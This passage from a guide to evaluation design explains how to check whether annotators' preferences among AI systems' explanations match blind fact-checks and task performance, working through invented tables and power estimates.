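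**A separate fact-check** shows whether the explanations that annotators call more factual really are. The checker counts false claims without knowing which system wrote each explanation or which one annotators preferred. The designer then compares the two sets of results:

| | A has fewer errors | Equal | B has fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators found A more factual** | 10 | 40 | 16 |
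| **Annotators found B more factual** | 4 | 20 | 10 |

In this invented example, annotators judged A more factual on 66 of 100 items. But the checker found a difference in accuracy on only 40 items, and B was more accurate on 26 of them. Annotators chose the more accurate explanation on 20 of those 40, no better than guessing. The report should present the checker's result as accuracy and the annotators' result as perceived accuracy.

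A small task shows whether an explanation helps. Each reader sees only one of an item's two explanations, then answers a question that the explanation should make easier but doesn't answer directly. For the bread item, that could be the question about the airtight bag. A third group should answer without any explanation, because the preferred explanation might be no better than none.

If people answer 75% of questions correctly with one system's explanations and 60% with the other's, a study needs about 200 answers per system for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Forty people could provide them by answering ten questions each, five with each system's explanations. Asking people how confident they are in each answer takes little time and can reveal explanations that persuade them without informing them. If readers will have to decide whether to trust a system, some questions should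 include wrong answers from it.

The designer can also use the same order as the experiment on plans. Readers see a short extract of each explanation, say which one they expect to help them, and then receive one of the two in full, chosen at random. If they answer 72% of questions correctly when given the explanation they chose and 71% when given the one they rejected, their preferences are almost no guide to what helps them. If the figures are 80% and 62%, preference is a reasonable substitute for the task on similar items, and later studies with similar readers can rely on it more.
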